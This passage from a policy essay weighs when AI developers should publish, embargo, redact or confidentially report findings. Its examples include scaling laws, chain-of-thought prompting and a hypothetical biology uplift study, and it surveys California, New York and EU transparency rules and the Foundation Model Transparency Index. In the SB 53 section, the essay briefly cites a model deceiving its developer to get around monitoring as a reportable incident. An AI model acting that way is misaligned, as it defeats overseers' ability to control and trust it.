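DeepMind's advice to train smaller models on more text was a method, and it clearly helped competitors. According to DeepMind's published formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would match Gopher's predicted loss with about 3.4 times less compute. Epoch AI's corrected constants reduce the saving to about twofold. When frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a saving in that range equals five to nine months of growth for a developer that had been following the old advice. The paper gave criminals nothing they could use, since they couldn't afford to train such a model. It benefited science, because outsiders found and corrected errors in the formula.

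If faster progress is harmful, DeepMind had a reasonable case for delaying this paper but a weaker one for never publishing it. Any company about to spend millions of dollars on a training run had a strong reason to repeat the experiment, and the Porian team later reached the same answer with models of less than a billion parameters. A delay would have preserved some of DeepMind's lead, but also left outsiders mistaken about how much compute a capable model required.

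Chain-of-thought prompting is also a method, but it is harder to keep secret. Google researchers reported in 2022 that the largest PaLM model solved 17.9% of a set of school mathematics problems when it answered directly, and 56.9% when the prompt showed it how to write out its steps. This required no retraining, so anyone with access to a capable model could have found the technique by trying different prompts. Christiano recalls that people found it independently more than once within two months of GPT-3's release.

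Withholding the paper would therefore have delayed the technique very little, and it would have misled people trying to measure what models could do. An evaluator who didn't know the technique would have reported 17.9% and underestimated the model by a factor of three. The technique also made models easier to monitor, because it put some of their reasoning into words. Its later consequences are harder to judge, since developers went on to build reasoning models by training on written reasoning. But they could have done so without Google's paper, and the case for publishing it was strong.

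The last case is a measurement showing that a model helps with dangerous biology. Suppose a developer gives 100 people without laboratory training a planning task related to making a pathogen. Half can use the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. With the model, 30 people succeed, compared with 10 without it. This result would barely help competitors build a better model, so the case for withholding it depends on the risk of misuse.

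An attacker would learn from the published result that the model is worth trying. If the model is already public and its safeguards are weak, the developer should fix them before publishing, as a software company fixes a flaw before anyone announces it. If the model is unreleased, an attacker can't use it yet, but an open-weight model may reach a similar level within months. Governments and the companies that make DNA to order could use that time to prepare. Defences against disease are often slow to develop, which is a reason to warn people early.

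People have publicly discussed AI's possible use in biological attacks for years. Officials need to know the size of the effect to decide whether to require safeguards, and the developer may be the only one who knows it. Officials can decide this without the exact task, the prompts that worked best or the participants' successful plans, all of which could help an attacker get the same results from the next open-weight model.

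## Ways to disclose part of a finding

A developer has several options between publishing a finding in full and keeping it secret. It can publish the result without the method, delay publication by a few months, remove passages, or tell only a government or a reviewer who has signed a contract. Developers can also agree on a common test and each report a score. Applying all of these to one finding is the easiest way to see who learns what.

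Suppose a developer finds a change to its training procedure that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles about every five months (log 2 / log 5 ≈ 0.43 years). The change therefore lets the developer train a model about five months earlier than it otherwise could.

Partial disclosure gives rivals, outside researchers and the public less than full publication would. If the developer published everything, a rival could try the change on small models within weeks and use it in its next large run. Outside researchers could repeat the small experiments, and the public would learn that a model of a given quality now takes half as much compute to train.

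| Form of disclosure | What a rival gains | What a reviewer gains | What the public gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result without the method | Knowledge that a twofold saving exists | Figures to check for consistency | A better forecast |
| Full publication after six months | The method, six months late | A full check, six months late | The same forecast, too late to be a warning |
| Publication after redaction | Any clues left in the text | A view on whether the conclusion holds, if the reviewer saw the original | The result, and the knowledge that something is missing |
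| Report to a government only | Nothing, unless it leaks | Nothing, unless the reviewer works for the government | Whatever the government does with it |
| Research access under contract | Nothing, unless it leaks | A direct measurement of the saving | Whatever the contract lets the reviewer publish |
| Score on a shared test set | Its position relative to the developer | A score to rerun, if the reviewer can use the base model | Comparable scores, but not the reason for a change |

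### Results and shared tests

Publishing only the size of the saving gives most people what they need. An official preparing for a certain level of AI capability would know to expect it about five months sooner, and wouldn't need to know why. A rival would also learn that the saving is possible. How much that helps them depends on the wording, since "a change to our training procedure" leaves them far more to try than "a change to the learning rate".

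Readers would have to trust the figure, however. The developer might have compared the new procedure with an outdated one, or measured the saving on small models and assumed that it held for large ones. It could address both doubts without describing the change, by publishing the compute and loss of every run with and without it. OpenAI disclosed much less for o1, publishing charts with no numbers on the compute axis.

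Developers could also reveal the change by reporting their models' losses on a shared test set. Under OpenAI's 2020 power law, doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%. The new procedure has the same effect with no extra compute, so a model that would have had a loss of 0.80 would reach about 0.77. Readers could see the improvement but couldn't tell whether it came from a better method, more chips or training text that resembled the test. If developers also reported their training compute, readers could at least rule out more chips. Microsoft has already reported a score on OpenAI's test set, so this can work when one company lends another its data.

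### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. It cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine DeepMind releasing the original transformer research for general use today. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that some papers can't be published at all.

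If a rival relied on the paper to learn of the training change, a six-month embargo would delay it by six months. If the rival needed one month to test the change and three to train a model with it, that model would appear ten months after the discovery instead of four. But if the rival found the change on its own in the fourth month, the last two months of the embargo would not delay it.

An embargo works fairly well for a method, because it protects the developer's lead for a limited time and then lets everyone check the work. It is less suitable for a forecast, since a warning that capable models will arrive five months early is no use if it is published six months late. A developer could avoid this problem by announcing the size of the saving immediately and publishing the method later.

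DeepMind reportedly withheld results as well as methods. In Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers say the company held back work in which Google's models performed worse, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Knowing that Gemini did badly on a test wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. If the researchers are right, some of the secrecy protected Google's image or its relations with a rival, and people who read only the published papers would get too favourable a view of Google's models.

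### Reviewers who see more than the public

In a redacted report, unlike a result without a method, readers know that something is missing, and often where. For the training change, the developer would probably keep the measured saving and remove the description. It would also have to check the remaining text and charts, since a chart label or a reference to earlier work might show an expert where to look. A reviewer who has read the original can say whether the conclusion depends on the missing parts, as METR did after Anthropic redacted its report.

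Giving a reviewer access under contract would provide a stronger check. The reviewer could train two sets of small models on the developer's servers, one with the change and one without, and measure the difference. Charnock and colleagues list ways other industries protect companies during such work. Reviewers sign non-disclosure agreements, use accounts that expire automatically and read sensitive documents in a room on site, while the company logs which files they open.

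These safeguards protect documents better than ideas. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies might carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. The training change might take only a sentence to describe, and a reviewer can't forget it on leaving. The reviewer could instead choose the model sizes and data while the developer applies the change without revealing it. The reviewer would then need independent records of the compute used, because the developer could exaggerate the saving by secretly training the changed models for longer.

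### What developers have to publish and what they have to report

American state laws require developers to publish how they manage risk, but not how they train models. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws. These developers have to publish two kinds of document:

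- a framework that explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
- a transparency report for each new frontier model, with basic facts such as its release date and intended uses, and summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators

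Neither document has to include the training method, data, compute or loss. The transparency report is due only when the developer makes the model available to others, and access mainly for development or testing doesn't count. The developer therefore never has to publish one for a model that stays inside the company.

California relies on confidential reporting for internal models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't obtain these summaries through the state's public records law. Developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. They have 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death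 or serious injury. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual report on incidents, but the law doesn't require a similar report on internal use.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but New York also requires developers to state in incident reports whether internal use was involved. Developers must report incidents to New York within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). New York's financial regulator can make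 further rules, so developers may eventually have to disclose more there than in California. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two.

The European Union asks for more technical information, though mostly in confidence. Its AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document their training methods and compute, and to show the documents to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training content. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their most powerful models, along with information about the models and enough time to evaluate them.

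The code leaves open what "appropriate" means. Access can follow best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative approach, and Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to the three access levels in their taxonomy. Even the highest level doesn't let evaluators retrain a model, so they couldn't use it to measure the saving from the training change.

In the American states, the change wouldn't have to appear in any published document. California's emergency office would hear of it only if it affected the developer's assessment of risk from internal use, and perhaps only as a line in a summary. The change could also reduce what the developer has to disclose. An equally capable model would take 0.8 × 10^26 operations instead of 1.6 × 10^26, which would put it below the threshold. Most Claude models released in 2026 are already below it, as Faisal reported. By 1 January 2027,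 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the definition.

Congress could still override state AI laws, though no federal statute had done so by 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants it to leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form AI legislation will take. California may act before Congress. On 18 November it published recommendations for new AI safety laws, including ongoing oversight of developers, Varona (2026)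 reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

### What developers disclose without being made to

The best measure of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 criteria. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated it as current in October 2026.

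| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM had the highest score in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest at 14. Among companies scored in both of the last two editions, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost between 2 and 6 points.

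These figures exaggerate both the rise in 2024 and the fall in 2025. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 criteria. In 2025 the researchers changed the criteria and made several stricter. Bommasani and colleagues write on the Index's website that only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, so the team had to gather the information on six companies itself.

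Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the training compute of its main model in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that companies in 2025 were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models. Google, OpenAI and four others scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

Most companies publish capability tests, which fits the view that measurements are safer to share than methods. But they often leave out details others would need to repeat the tests, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Rivals would learn little about training from that overlap, but a large overlap would make a company's scores look less impressive, which gives the company a reason not to disclose it.

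Five leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low score but see little benefit in a high one. If so, public rankings can discourage extreme secrecy but won't bring much more openness.

A company's public promise to report on its models doesn't guarantee that a report will come out before people start using them. At a summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. When Google made a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, it published no model card (its equivalent of a system card). Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) recounts that a six-page card followed three weeks later.

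### Evaluators inside the company

Reviewers who depend on a company's invitation for their next study have a reason to soften criticism, because the company can stop inviting them. A company that prepares the evidence can also leave out anything unfavorable.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to one proposed remedy, hosting embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside the company with continuing access to its staff, records and unreleased models, instead of receiving a nearly finished model shortly before release. In the case of the training change, an embedded evaluator could see the trial results as they came in, including any that showed a saving of only 20%, which would make it harder for the developer to publish only its best result. METR had a similar arrangement at Anthropic for eleven weeks, but only for a single study.

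Evaluators who work inside a company for a long time may come to share its view of the risks, and the company can still restrict what they see. A contract can reduce those restrictions by specifying how long the evaluators stay and which records they are entitled to see. Charnock and colleagues point to a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including technical access adequate for the system being tested. Companies and evaluators that adopt it would have less to negotiate each time.

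The contract should also specify who decides the final text. Leaving that to the evaluators, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes, would protect unwelcome findings better than METR's arrangement with Anthropic did. But a developer might then show the evaluators less, since it couldn't be sure of keeping a valuable method out of the report.

SB 53 already lets developers redact the documents they publish under the law to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. New York has the same requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. An investigator could later compare the original with the published version, which should deter companies from giving a false reason to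 hide an embarrassing result.

The rule covers only documents that the law requires, so it didn't apply to METR's report. SB 53 also bans false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and a developer's compliance with its own framework. A developer that claimed a twofold saving when the true figure was 1.3 would probably not violate that ban. Redaction rules for voluntary reports could cover such claims by requiring statements from both the developer and an evaluator. The developer would say that it had removed the description of the training change to protect a trade secret, and an evaluator who had read the removed pages would say whether those pages supported the twofold figure.
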